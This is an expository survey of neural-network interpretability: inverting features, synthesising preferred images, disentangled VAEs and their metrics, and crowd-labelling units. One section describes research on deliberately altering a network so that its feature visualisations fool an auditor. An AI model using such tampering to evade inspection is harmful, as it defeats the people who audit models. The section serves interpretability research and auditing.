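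If the images *x*ᵢ all have the same features, with probabilities *p*ᵢ, the best prediction *f* minimises Σᵢ *p*ᵢ‖*x*ᵢ − *f*‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, the average of the possible images. Suppose the features show that one of two pixels is bright but not which, so that (0, 8) and (8, 0) are equally likely. Predicting either one gives an error of 0 or 128 with equal probability, which averages 64. Predicting (4, 4) always gives 32. The network therefore returns a grey blur that matches neither image and may not even have the same features. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method would return one of the two sharp images, possibly the wrong one.

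Blur in these predictions thus shows what the features leave undetermined. For AlexNet, the error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Yet colours and the rough positions of large objects could still be recovered from the class scores, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers had lost both. A likely reason is that much of this information is in small activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the five highest class scores contributed little to the reconstruction and that the other 995 held most of the information. A trained network can learn to use a pattern of small differences that a search accepting a small mismatch can easily miss.

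The trained network also learns what photographs usually look like, so it can add details that the features do not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted hand-designed features computed from greyscale images, and their network still coloured the grass and sky, usually correctly. A green lawn in a reconstruction therefore does not prove that the features represent green. Their method also produced somewhat realistic pictures from random values for AlexNet's fully connected layers.

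To test whether AlexNet's class scores preserve colour, they changed a red apple to green and to blue, and the reconstructions from those scores recovered the colour. A network relying only on what apples usually look like would be unlikely to produce a blue one. They also replaced all the non-zero activations in the first fully connected layer with the same value, and the reconstruction hardly changed. Nearly all the information their network used was therefore in which units were active, not how strongly.

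### What a prior adds to a preferred image

Activation maximisation needs priors even more than inversion does, because its target is a single unit's response rather than thousands of activations. Take a unit that responds only to the first of two pixels, so its activation is *x*₁. Suppose the search maximises

*x*₁ − ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂²) − ½*k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²,

where *k* is the strength of the smoothness penalty. Without this penalty, the best image is (1, 0). With *k* = 10, it is about (0.52, 0.48). The second pixel is now almost as bright as the first, though the unit ignores it. A prior has the most influence on the parts of an image that matter least to the unit.

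Plain synthesis also favours images that are rare overall, because of the division by *p*(*x*) in Bayes' rule. Adding a perfect prior log *p*(*x*) to the unit's log probability would cancel this division, and the search would then find the most probable image given that the unit is on. Such an image can include grass either because the unit detects grass or because grass usually appears beside what it detects.

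### Blurring and clipping

For photograph classifiers, the plain search produces extreme pixel values and fine, repetitive patterns. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) tentatively suggest a reason for the fine patterns. In the networks they examined, the five first-layer edge filters for the coarsest detail had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest detail averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds would need larger weights for the weaker responses. The gradient would pass back through these larger weights, so each step of the search would change fine detail too much.

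Their search alternates between a step that increases the unit's activation *a* and an operation *r* that makes the image more regular:

*x* ← *r*(*x* + η ∂*a*/∂*x*).

They tried four such operations:

- Decay shrinks every pixel value slightly.
- Blurring removes fine detail, usually every few steps to save time.
- The first kind of clipping sets pixels with small values to zero.
- The second kind sets pixels to zero if they contribute little to the activation, which the method estimates by multiplying each pixel by its gradient.

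Yosinski and colleagues looked at pictures from 300 random combinations of settings and picked four combinations that complemented one another. The one they considered best used very slight decay and a blur every fourth step, with no clipping.

Decay and blurring contain no information about objects, so the shapes in these pictures must come from the network. In some pictures of beetles, the structure extended over more than 100 pixels, which is good evidence that the classifier had learned more than local texture. The blur removes fine detail, so the lack of it does not show that the unit ignores such detail. Yosinski and colleagues report that people can guess the class from a set of these pictures in nearly every case, but the researchers chose the settings and many of the examples for being interpretable.

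Synthesis can also reveal responses that don't appear in the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. One channel in the fifth layer responded most strongly to dog faces, and its top nine photographs all showed dogs. It also responded to flowers on a blanket in another image. The synthetic pictures partly showed this response, but the nine photographs and their deconvnet projections contained no flowers.

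### Separate pictures for different triggers

A single search usually finds one kind of image, even if a unit responds to several. *Multifaceted feature visualisation*, another 2016 method, makes a separate picture for each kind by starting each search from an average of real images and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. The starting image can contribute colours and layout, so these are weaker evidence about the unit than details the search adds.

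In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) compared this method with a new one of their own, which has a very different prior. The two methods often agreed about what a hidden unit detects, which is useful because features that appear under both priors are more likely to come from the unit.

They also studied why some class units produced patches of texture instead of whole objects. For five classes, including school buses and tabby cats, they moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into a new class and retrained the network. The synthesised pictures for the new classes then showed whole objects, such as a bus with wheels and windows. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had this standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps, whose synthesised pictures had shown whole objects from the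 start. The fragmented pictures therefore seem to be due more to the variety within a class than to a failure of the method.

### Synthesis with a generator network

Nguyen and colleagues' new method used a *generator network*, similar to Dosovitskiy and Brox's inversion network, that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. The network was trained both to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's features and to produce images that another network could not distinguish from real photographs. The second goal favours sharp images over blurry averages.

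The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

*ŷ* = arg max [*a*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖],

where *y* is the code, *G* is the generator and *a* is the activation of the unit under study. All the weights stay fixed. The result always comes from the generator, so it usually looks much more like a photograph than Yosinski and colleagues' pictures do.

This prior contains a lot of information about objects, so Nguyen and colleagues tested how much it contributes to the pictures. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered versions of them. They altered the photographs by randomly shuffling their quarters for the first network, swapping their colour channels for the second, and blurring them for the third. With the same generator for all three, the pictures for units trained on altered classes had jumbled parts, wrong colours and washed-out detail respectively.

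This is the best control in the early work on synthesis. It shows that the generator does not force every picture to have normal colours and a coherent object. But it doesn't show whether a normal detail in a normal picture comes from the unit or the generator, because the generator can still supply any detail that doesn't affect the unit's activation.

Nguyen and colleagues argue, for example, that if a picture synthesised for the "lawn mower" unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit uses grass. This inference is weak when the generator has learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass.

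An unclear picture could mean either that the unit has no clear preference or that the generator can't draw what the unit prefers. The generator drew human and animal faces badly for hidden units, and its pictures became less clear for networks whose design differed more from AlexNet's.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognisable it was. They defended this choice by arguing that nobody could measure interpretability rigorously. Because they chose the settings this way, a picture's recognisability is not independent evidence that it represents the unit accurately.

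### Misleading pictures on purpose

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that the images synthesised from them were wrong, while the networks behaved almost the same on photographs. Their method used a small classifier, *E*, that can output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. *E* can tell them apart because the search for a synthetic image starts from noise and passes through images that look nothing like photographs.

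Suppose unit *F* detects feathers and unit *D* detects doughnuts. Geirhos and colleagues build a new unit *A* that responds like *F* to photographs but like *D* during the search. The table shows one way to do this, with illustrative activations.

| | Photograph of feathers | Image during the search |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, doughnut unit | 1 | 6 |
| *F*, feather unit | 8 | 2 |
| *E*, classifier | 1 | 0 |
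| *B* = max(*D* − 100*E*, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| *C* = max(*F* − 100(1 − *E*), 0) | 8 | 0 |
| *A* = *B* + *C* | 8 | 6 |

During the search, *C* is off, so the gradient goes only through *D*, and the picture for *A* shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues replaced every class unit in Inception-V1 this way. Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because *E* occasionally made mistakes. In another version, the pictures showed the *Mona Lisa*.

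Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so they added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. The added units then direct the search to a pattern the researchers chose. In a ResNet-50, this made the synthetic images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

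Such sabotage may be rare, but a company could use it to hide what a model does from an auditor who relies on these pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend against using synthetic pictures to audit a model that somebody else trained.

They also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the synthetic picture's activations in every layer with those from real photographs. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Synthetic pictures scored near 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. Layers that supposedly detect object parts therefore responded to a synthetic cat about as they would to a photograph of something else.

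This is strong evidence that the picture doesn't show how the network normally processes cats, but weaker evidence that it shows the wrong features, since an image filled with fifty correct cat's eyes would also produce unusual activations in many layers. The experiment tested only one synthesis method, and only on class units.

### What the maximum can tell us

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well one can predict a unit's response *f*(*x*) to a new image from the two images that activate it most and least and the activations they produce. A guess halfway between the maximum and the minimum is wrong by at most half the range. They proved that for neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee a correct answer about whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

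For example, one unit could compute 0.75*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ and another 0.25*x*₁ + 0.75*x*₂, where the pixels *x*₁ and *x*₂ are between 0 and 1. Both units have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical, even though the image (1, 0) gives 0.75 in the first unit and 0.25 in the second. If the image's norm were fixed instead, the image that maximises each unit would be proportional to its weights, as with first-layer filters, and the two visualisations would differ.

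Prediction is possible for more restricted functions, such as constant functions, linear functions of a single input, or functions known to change only slowly as the image changes. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it does not show that predictions usually fail for trained networks. Researchers also generally have other evidence, such as photographs that activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues still consider synthetic pictures useful for forming hypotheses, as long as other methods test them.

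### Visualisation for modern networks

The basic search has changed little. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still starts from plain gradient ascent on the pixels. *SALVE* (2025) applies the search to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activations with a few active features. *SALVE* penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image at each step. Mahendran and Vedaldi found in 2016 that random shifts give larger and crisper structures.

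*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with a search for an image whose activations have the same statistics as those of real photographs. For each channel in a few layers, the method sorts the activations of the synthetic image and of the reference photographs and compares them in order. For example, if a channel has the values (5, 0, 9, 1) in the synthetic image and (2, 7, 0, 0) in the reference, the method pairs 9 with 7, 5 with 2, 1 with 0 and 0 with 0. The mean squared difference is (4 + 9 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 3.5. Sorting discards the positions of the values in the image but preserves the number of high ones. If photographs of dogs usually produce a few strong responses in an eye channel, a picture covered with eyes will produce too many to match them.

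Görgün and colleagues tested whether CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text, could identify the class from a synthetic image. MACO, the main competing method, takes the strength of each spatial frequency from typical photographs and optimises only how the frequencies line up. ViT-L-16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Correct first guess by CLIP | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 |
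|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 63.5% | 68.2% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 7.2% | 3.9% |

A study with 58 people also favoured VITAL. Its images are far more recognisable than those from older methods, including for newer designs, where the older methods mostly produce repeated fragments. For ViT-L-16, VITAL scored higher than the photographs, so the test probably measures how typical a picture looks rather than how accurately it represents a unit.

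VITAL's pictures of classes are hard to interpret because their realism comes from reference photographs. In the basic version, these are random images with the correct label, and the search matches their activations in earlier layers without using the class unit's own weights. Randomising those weights would leave the picture of a dog unchanged, so the picture shows what the earlier layers preserve about dog photographs, not what the "dog" unit uses. Görgün and colleagues object to generator networks because nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study, but their own reference photographs create a similar problem.

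VITAL is better justified for hidden units, because its references are the image patches that activate the unit most. It also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, to leave out things like the grass behind a bird's beak. These weights come from layer-wise relevance propagation, but Sixt and colleagues found that many methods of this kind depend very little on the unit they are supposed to explain. Keeping the reference patches fixed and computing the relevance for a different unit would show how much of the picture depends on the unit itself.

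## Latent variables that learn their own meaning, from 2015

Researchers use inversion and synthesis to interpret a network's units after training. The structured image models of the 2000s didn't need this, because their designers chose each latent variable and wrote the rule that turned it into pixels. Around 2015, researchers began to let a neural network learn this rule, and they designed the training so that each latent variable would tend to take on its own meaning. If one variable controls only the lighting and another only the turn of a head, the model has a *disentangled representation*.

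### The variational autoencoder

Most of this work builds on the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The model draws its latent variables *z* from independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. A neural network, the *decoder*, then turns *z* into an image. Inferring *z* exactly from an image *x* is intractable with such a decoder, and sampling would require a long search for every image. A second network, the *encoder*, therefore estimates *z* in one pass. For each latent variable, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a Gaussian *q*(*z* | *x*).

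Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

The first term is the log probability that the decoder gives to the original image, averaged over draws of *z* from the encoder's Gaussian. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far that Gaussian is from the prior *p*(*z*). The total is a lower bound on log *p*(*x*). For a single latent variable the divergence is

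½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

If the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the divergence is 0, but the variable carries no information about the image. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the variable specifies a fairly exact value, and the divergence is 3.8. Storing information about the image increases the divergence, so the model does it only where it raises the image's log-probability by at least as much.

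Training the encoder requires passing the gradient through a random draw. Kingma and Welling write the draw as *z* = μ + σε, where ε comes from a fixed standard Gaussian, so that *z* changes smoothly with μ and σ. The procedure doesn't assign a particular role to any latent variable.

### Batches in which one thing changes

In *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015) assigned roles to latent variables by choosing which images to train on. *Inverse graphics* means recovering from a picture the description a graphics program would need to draw it. Of the network's 200 latent variables, the first was meant to represent the horizontal turn of a face, the second its vertical tilt, and the third the direction of the light. The other 197 were meant to represent everything else, such as identity and expression.

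They trained it on about 12,000 batches of 20 faces. The faces came from a three-dimensional computer model, so the researchers could change one property and hold the others fixed. A training step for the turn of the head works as follows:

1. The encoder computes the latent variables for a batch in which only the turn changes.
2. The procedure replaces every variable except the first with its average over the batch. If three images have the codes (−1, 4, 2), (0, 5, 2) and (1, 6, 2), they become (−1, 5, 2), (0, 5, 2) and (1, 5, 2).
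3. The decoder reconstructs the images from these altered codes. Only the first variable differs between them, so the decoder has nothing else with which to account for the turn.
4. In the backward pass, the first variable receives its normal gradient. The others receive a weak signal, scaled down by a factor of 100, that moves them towards their batch averages. In the example it pushes the 4 and the 6 towards 5.

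The researchers chose which property each variable would stand for and needed images sorted accordingly, so the names came from people. They never gave the network any angles, and it learned how to render by itself.

On test images, the variables for tilt and light followed the true values fairly smoothly. The variable for the turn of the head jumped where the face looks straight ahead, apparently because the encoder treats left and right profiles separately. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the network with an ordinary VAE. They changed the VAE variable that varied most when the head turned, and got a much worse picture of the turned face. This comparison favours their method, because the VAE may spread the turn over several variables, in which case changing only one could not reproduce it. A fairer test would move along the best direction in the VAE's latent space.

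They also trained a network on about 1,200 chair designs, with one variable for rotation, and tested it on about 150 others. Some of the new chairs rotated smoothly, while others jumped between a few fixed angles. The network added arms to one chair when the input picture neither showed them nor ruled them out. A decoded image can therefore contain guesses based on the training set, as a generator network's pictures do.

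### A few labels

In *Inducing Interpretable Representations with Variational Autoencoders* (2016), Siddharth, Paige and colleagues split the latent variables for a handwritten digit into one for which digit it is and a group for its style. They acknowledge that this split alone does not guarantee that the variables take these roles, so they labelled some of the images. With 10 labelled images per digit, the encoder misidentified 12.2% of MNIST test images, and with 100 it misidentified 4.2%. On photographs of house numbers, its error rate with 100 labels per digit was 30.3%, compared with 36.0% for an earlier method.

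These error rates show that the identity variable contains the digit's identity, but not whether the style variables contain it too. To test this, Siddharth and colleagues encoded a digit, kept its style, changed only the identity and decoded the result. The published examples show new digits in the old style, as they should if identity and style are separated. Running a separate digit classifier on many such images would have measured how often the decoded digit matched the chosen identity.

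### What β does

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, tried to separate the variables without labels or sorted batches. They changed the VAE objective by a single factor:

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − β KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. A larger β increases the penalty for storing information. At β = 4, the penalty for the same code rises from 3.8 to 15.2. If that code adds 10 to the log probability of the image, storing it improves the objective at β = 1 but worsens it at β = 4. The model can store the value less precisely or drop it, and it is most likely to lose factors that change few pixels. Higgins and colleagues found that a high β can produce blurry reconstructions and lose such factors.

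Why a higher price should also separate the factors is less obvious. The clearest account comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Averaged over the training set, the divergence equals

*I*(*x*; *z*) + KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ Πⱼ *q*(*z*ⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(*q*(*z*ⱼ) ‖ *p*(*z*ⱼ)),

where *q*(*z*) is the distribution of the latent variables over all the training images. The first term is the information that the variables carry about the image. The second, the *total correlation*, is zero only when the variables are independent of one another. The third keeps each variable close to its prior. Raising β penalises all three, so it encourages independence but also discards information that the reconstruction needs.

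Chen and colleagues therefore put the extra weight only on the total correlation. Kim and Mnih (2018) did the same in *Disentangling by Factorising*, using an additional network to estimate it. Both groups reported a better trade-off between separation and image quality than β-VAE. But independence is not enough, because, as Kim and Mnih note, variables that ignore the image have a total correlation of zero. Higgins and colleagues add that principal components can also be independent without matching the factors that generated the data.

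### Latent traversals

To see what a variable represents, researchers usually make a *latent traversal*. They encode an image, change one latent variable in steps while keeping the others fixed, and decode the result at each step. Higgins and colleagues varied each variable from −3 to 3, which covers nearly the whole prior. On photographs of celebrities, with β = 250, one variable turned the head, another changed the expression and a third changed the hair. On chairs, with β = 5, one variable changed the style of the legs, and the decoder drew an armchair on a round office-chair base, a combination absent from the training data. The ordinary VAE mixed such changes, with one variable altering the turn of the head, the expression and the apparent gender together.

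A row of such pictures is easy to read, but it cannot show what the model has left out. In an example from Kim and Mnih, a β-VAE trained on simple shapes used three variables, for horizontal position, vertical position and size. Each traversal looks clean, but the model ignored orientation, and only comparing the reconstructions with the originals reveals this.

A traversal also depends on choices the reader may not notice. A variable that only turns the head in one photograph might change the hair in another. Chen and colleagues showed some variables in only one direction, because the attribute didn't appear in the other. Kim and Mnih argue that comparing methods reliably would require many starting images, several training runs and several stages of training, which would produce too many images to inspect by eye. They still consider traversals useful for noticing that a model has failed.

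When a data set has no labels, Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β by looking at the traversals. On the simple shapes, this gave a value close to the one that scored best on their numerical measure, which gives the practice some support. But traversals selected for looking clean are not independent evidence about the method, and neither were Nguyen and colleagues' synthesised pictures.

### Two measures of disentanglement

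Eastwood and Williams (2018) noted in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* that visual inspection was still the standard way to evaluate these models. The numerical alternatives require data whose true factors are known. Higgins and colleagues made such a dataset, with 737,280 images covering every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 by 32 positions.

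To compute their measure, the researchers generate pairs of images that share one factor, such as size, but differ at random in everything else. They encode both images, take the absolute difference in each latent variable and average over many pairs. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was fixed, and its accuracy is the score. If one variable represents size alone, its average difference will be near zero when size is fixed, which makes the prediction easy.

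| Representation | Score |
|---|---|
| True factors | 100% |
| Inverse graphics network | 99.3% |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 99.2% |
| Ten principal components | 84.9% |
| InfoGAN | 73.5% |
| Ordinary VAE | 61.6% |
| Raw pixels | 45.8% |

InfoGAN is a generator network trained so that another network can recover some of its inputs from the picture. One measure of a representation is how easily a linear classifier can identify the fixed factor from it. By this measure, β-VAE did as well without supervision as Kulkarni and colleagues' network did with sorted batches. Principal components also scored high, even though they do not generally match the factors in images like these. A high score therefore does not show that each factor has its own variable, since the classifier can combine several variables.

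It can also give a model credit for a factor that the model doesn't encode. In Kim and Mnih's example, the average differences might be (0, 0.9, 0.8) with horizontal position fixed, (0.9, 0, 0.8) with vertical position fixed, (0.9, 0.9, 0) with size fixed and (0.9, 0.9, 0.8) with orientation fixed. The classifier learns to answer "orientation" whenever no entry is near zero, so the model scores 100%. Kim and Mnih's own measure replaces the classifier with a vote. It finds the variable that varies least, relative to its usual spread, and each variable can vote for only one factor. With three variables, it can identify at most three of these four factors, for a score of 75%.

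Chen and colleagues' *mutual information gap* dispenses with the classifier. For each true factor *v*, it compares the two latent variables that carry the most information about it:

gap = (*I*₁ − *I*₂) / *H*(*v*),

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the largest and second-largest amounts of information and *H*(*v*) is the entropy of the factor. The score is the average gap over all factors. A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If one variable carries 1.8 bits about it and the next carries 0.2, the gap is 0.8. If two variables carry 1 bit each, it is 0.

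This measure rewards a representation for storing each factor in a single variable, even if that variable also stores other factors. If one variable determined both size and position and the others carried no information about either, the gaps for size and position would both be 1. The measure can also penalise a sensible code. Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE represented rotation with two variables that behaved like the sine and cosine of the angle, a standard way to describe a direction. Since both variables carry similar amounts of information about the angle, the gap for rotation would probably be close to zero.

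### Why images alone cannot pick the axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem has no general solution. Suppose *z*₁ turns a head and *z*₂ moves the light, and both are independent standard Gaussians. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2.

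The joint density of *z*₁ and *z*₂ depends only on *z*₁² + *z*₂², which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the rotated variables *u*₁ and *u*₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second decoder can rotate *u* back to *z* and then do exactly what the first decoder does. Both models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities.

But the variables in the two models mean different things. Raising *u*₁ by 1 raises *z*₁ and *z*₂ by 0.71 each, which turns the head and moves the light at the same time. No number of photographs can determine which pair of variables is right, because both models give every photograph the same probability. If an encoder's outputs match one pair, each output is a mixture of the two variables in the other pair.

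Even a person would sometimes struggle to choose between *z* and *u*. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are an object's horizontal and vertical position, a traversal of *u*₁ moves the object along a diagonal, which also looks like a clean factor. We prefer the horizontal and vertical axes by convention, and a model trained only on images has no access to that convention.

The theorem covers any prior whose variables are independent, not only Gaussians. If two variables are uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each value to a Gaussian one, rotate the pair, and convert back. Rotating the uniform values directly would not work, because it turns the square of possible values into a diamond. For example, the pair (0.84, 0.5) converts to (1, 0), rotates to (0.71, −0.71), and converts back to (0.76, 0.24). The new variables are also independent and uniform, and each depends on both of the original ones.

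The theorem concerns arbitrary models, so it leaves open whether particular methods work on particular data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the data. The VAE has one such bias because its encoder gives each variable a separate σ. Suppose an image determines *z*₁ to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and *z*₂ to within 0.5, with independent Gaussian errors. The encoder can represent this exactly. After the rotation, the errors in *u*₁ and *u*₂ are correlated. Separate values of σ cannot represent that correlation, and even the best approximation lowers the VAE objective by about 0.96. If the image determined both factors equally precisely, the objective would be the same for either pair. The VAE can therefore find the right axes in some data sets but not in others.

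### Testing more than 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues then measured how often the methods succeed. They trained β-VAE and five related methods on seven data sets, with six settings of the penalty and 50 random starts for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. Training and evaluating them took the equivalent of about two and a half years on a single graphics processor.

No method was consistently best, and the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. The method and the penalty setting together explained 59%. The rest came from the random start, so a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

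The researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good models without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings that had worked elsewhere helped only a little. When the researchers took the best setting from one random start and tried it with another, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and measure. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, barely above chance, when the measure changed too.

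In the same experiment, five of the six measures tended to rank models similarly, though how closely depended on the data set. The exception was *modularity*, which measures whether each variable depends on at most one factor, the requirement the mutual information gap omits. An extended version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (2020), reports that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

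People had also hoped that disentangled representations would let a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues measured this by dividing a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after training on 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio, though they caution that few of their models were well disentangled. They did not test whether people found the variables easier to understand.

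All six methods were VAE variants with the same architecture and ten latent variables, and most of the data sets were simple synthetic pictures, so the results do not rule out a better unsupervised method. They still cast doubt on earlier comparisons, because the random start can change the scores so much that a difference between two methods means little.

### Information that does pick the axes

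A little extra information can be enough to rule out the rotated solution. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors, without labels showing which factors they share or how many. For example, if only the head turns between two images, (*z*₁, *z*₂) might go from (1, 1) to (2, 1). In the rotated variables, the same change goes from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, −0.71), so both variables change instead of one. A model that must explain each pair with as few changes as possible will therefore use the unrotated variables. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the second image as an intervention that redraws a random subset of the factors. Successive moments of a video could supply such pairs without labelling.

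Other methods need more human input. In Chen and Batmanghelich's *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (2019), a user says whether two images are alike in one chosen respect. Shu, Chen and colleagues worked out which kinds of supervision guarantee disentanglement in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019). They compared labels for some factors, pairs that match in a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor, and their experiments agreed with the theory.

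Another response is to add assumptions instead of supervision. Latent variables are *identifiable* if the distribution of the data determines them, apart from trivial changes such as their order or sign. Locatello and colleagues cite such results for signals that change over time. For example, suppose *z*₁ has a variance of 4 and *z*₂ a variance of 1 in one stretch of video, and the reverse in another. The covariance of *u*₁ and *u*₂ is half the variance of *z*₂ minus half that of *z*₁, so it is −1.5 in the first stretch and 1.5 in the second. Only the original variables are independent in both stretches, which makes them identifiable.

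Sparse coding also favours particular axes, because its penalty is lower for one large coefficient than for the two smaller ones that a 45-degree rotation would produce. The sparse autoencoders that supply features to SALVE, the 2025 visualisation method in the previous section, use the same kind of penalty. According to classical theory, if images are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian parts, those parts are identifiable. This guarantee no longer holds when the decoder is an unrestricted neural network, because the network can undo any scrambling of the variables.

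None of these conditions labels the variables, so someone still has to inspect traversals to find out what each one represents. If every pair of training images shows an object moving along a diagonal, the model will correctly learn a variable for diagonal movement. An identified variable may also correspond to nothing that people have a word for.

### Scenes with several objects

A fixed list of factors suits pictures of one object, but in a photograph of two cars, "horizontal position" could refer to either car. Kulkarni and colleagues recognized this problem in 2015, noting that real scenes contain an unknown number of objects that enter and leave the frame.

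The structured models that Williams advocated in 2023 avoid this problem by giving each object its own variables. Neural networks would learn the parts of such a model instead of replacing it. He contrasted these models with large image generators, including DALL-E and diffusion models, which produced impressive pictures from a representation that does not separate the objects. Users had reported that DALL-E made mistakes with more than three objects and sometimes gave one object's features to another.

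Users can have some control over a picture even if the model does not represent each object separately. Williams describes a method that uses the operators AND, OR and NOT to combine several diffusion models, for example to draw a horse on a beach or a grass plain when it is not sunny. The user can choose what appears in the picture, but cannot correct only the horse's pose, because no variable represents the horse.

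## Testing whether features are understandable, from 2013

Someone has to judge what a picture of a feature shows before it counts as evidence, and in most of the work so far, the person judging had also invented the method. As late as 2018, Hadji and Wildes observed that empirical studies of convolutional networks had mostly produced visualisations.

An inventor's own judgment of a method's pictures is weak evidence, partly because the inventor usually chooses which units to print. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, credit this concern to Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who raised it in 2015. The displays also rarely include a baseline, such as pictures made the same way for an arbitrary mixture of units. Hardly any picture could have counted against the method, because the researcher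 can say that a unit detects what its pictures share if they look alike, or call the unit invariant if they differ, much as Zeiler and colleagues did with their fourth-layer feature in 2011.

### Random directions

A layer's activations for an image *x* form a list of numbers φ(*x*), one for each unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took the usual search for a unit's strongest images and applied it to random mixtures of units. They drew a random list of weights *v*, called a *direction*, and looked for the images that maximise

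φ(*x*) · *v*.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in AlexNet and in a network trained on MNIST digits, using images that the networks had not trained on. The images that scored highest along a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that activated a single unit most. For example, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a round lower stroke, and the highest-scoring images for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in the individual units.

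They judged the images by eye and gave no score, so their conclusion has the same weakness as the work they criticised. But their comparison shows that coherent top images don't prove a unit is special.

A mixture of units can look like a detector for one thing when judged only by the images that activate it most. Suppose one unit detects dogs and another detects wheels, and each gives 10 for a clear example and 0 for anything else. The mixture 0.6 × dogs + 0.8 × wheels gives 8 for a clear wheel and 6 for a clear dog. Its strongest images all show wheels, and dogs appear only further down the list, so it looks like a wheel detector.

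### Asking strangers to name the units

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues paid crowd workers to name what units responded to. They studied a network with AlexNet's design, trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels named only the scene, not the objects in it.

The researchers first measured which part of an image affects each unit's activation. They made about 5,000 copies of each photograph, covered a different small patch in each copy, and recorded which patches changed the unit's activation. In the last pooling layer, a unit's receptive field is 195 pixels wide, but the part that affected its activation was only about 72 pixels wide on average.

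Workers then saw the 60 image regions that most strongly activated a unit. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the regions that did not fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. The share of regions that fit is the unit's *precision*. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%, meaning more than 45 of the 60 regions fit the theme.

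Zhou and colleagues found that 15 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. The number of units that detected each kind of object correlated more strongly with how often that object was the best clue to a scene (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). This supports the labels, because arbitrary labels would be unlikely to correlate so strongly with how useful the objects are for recognizing scenes.

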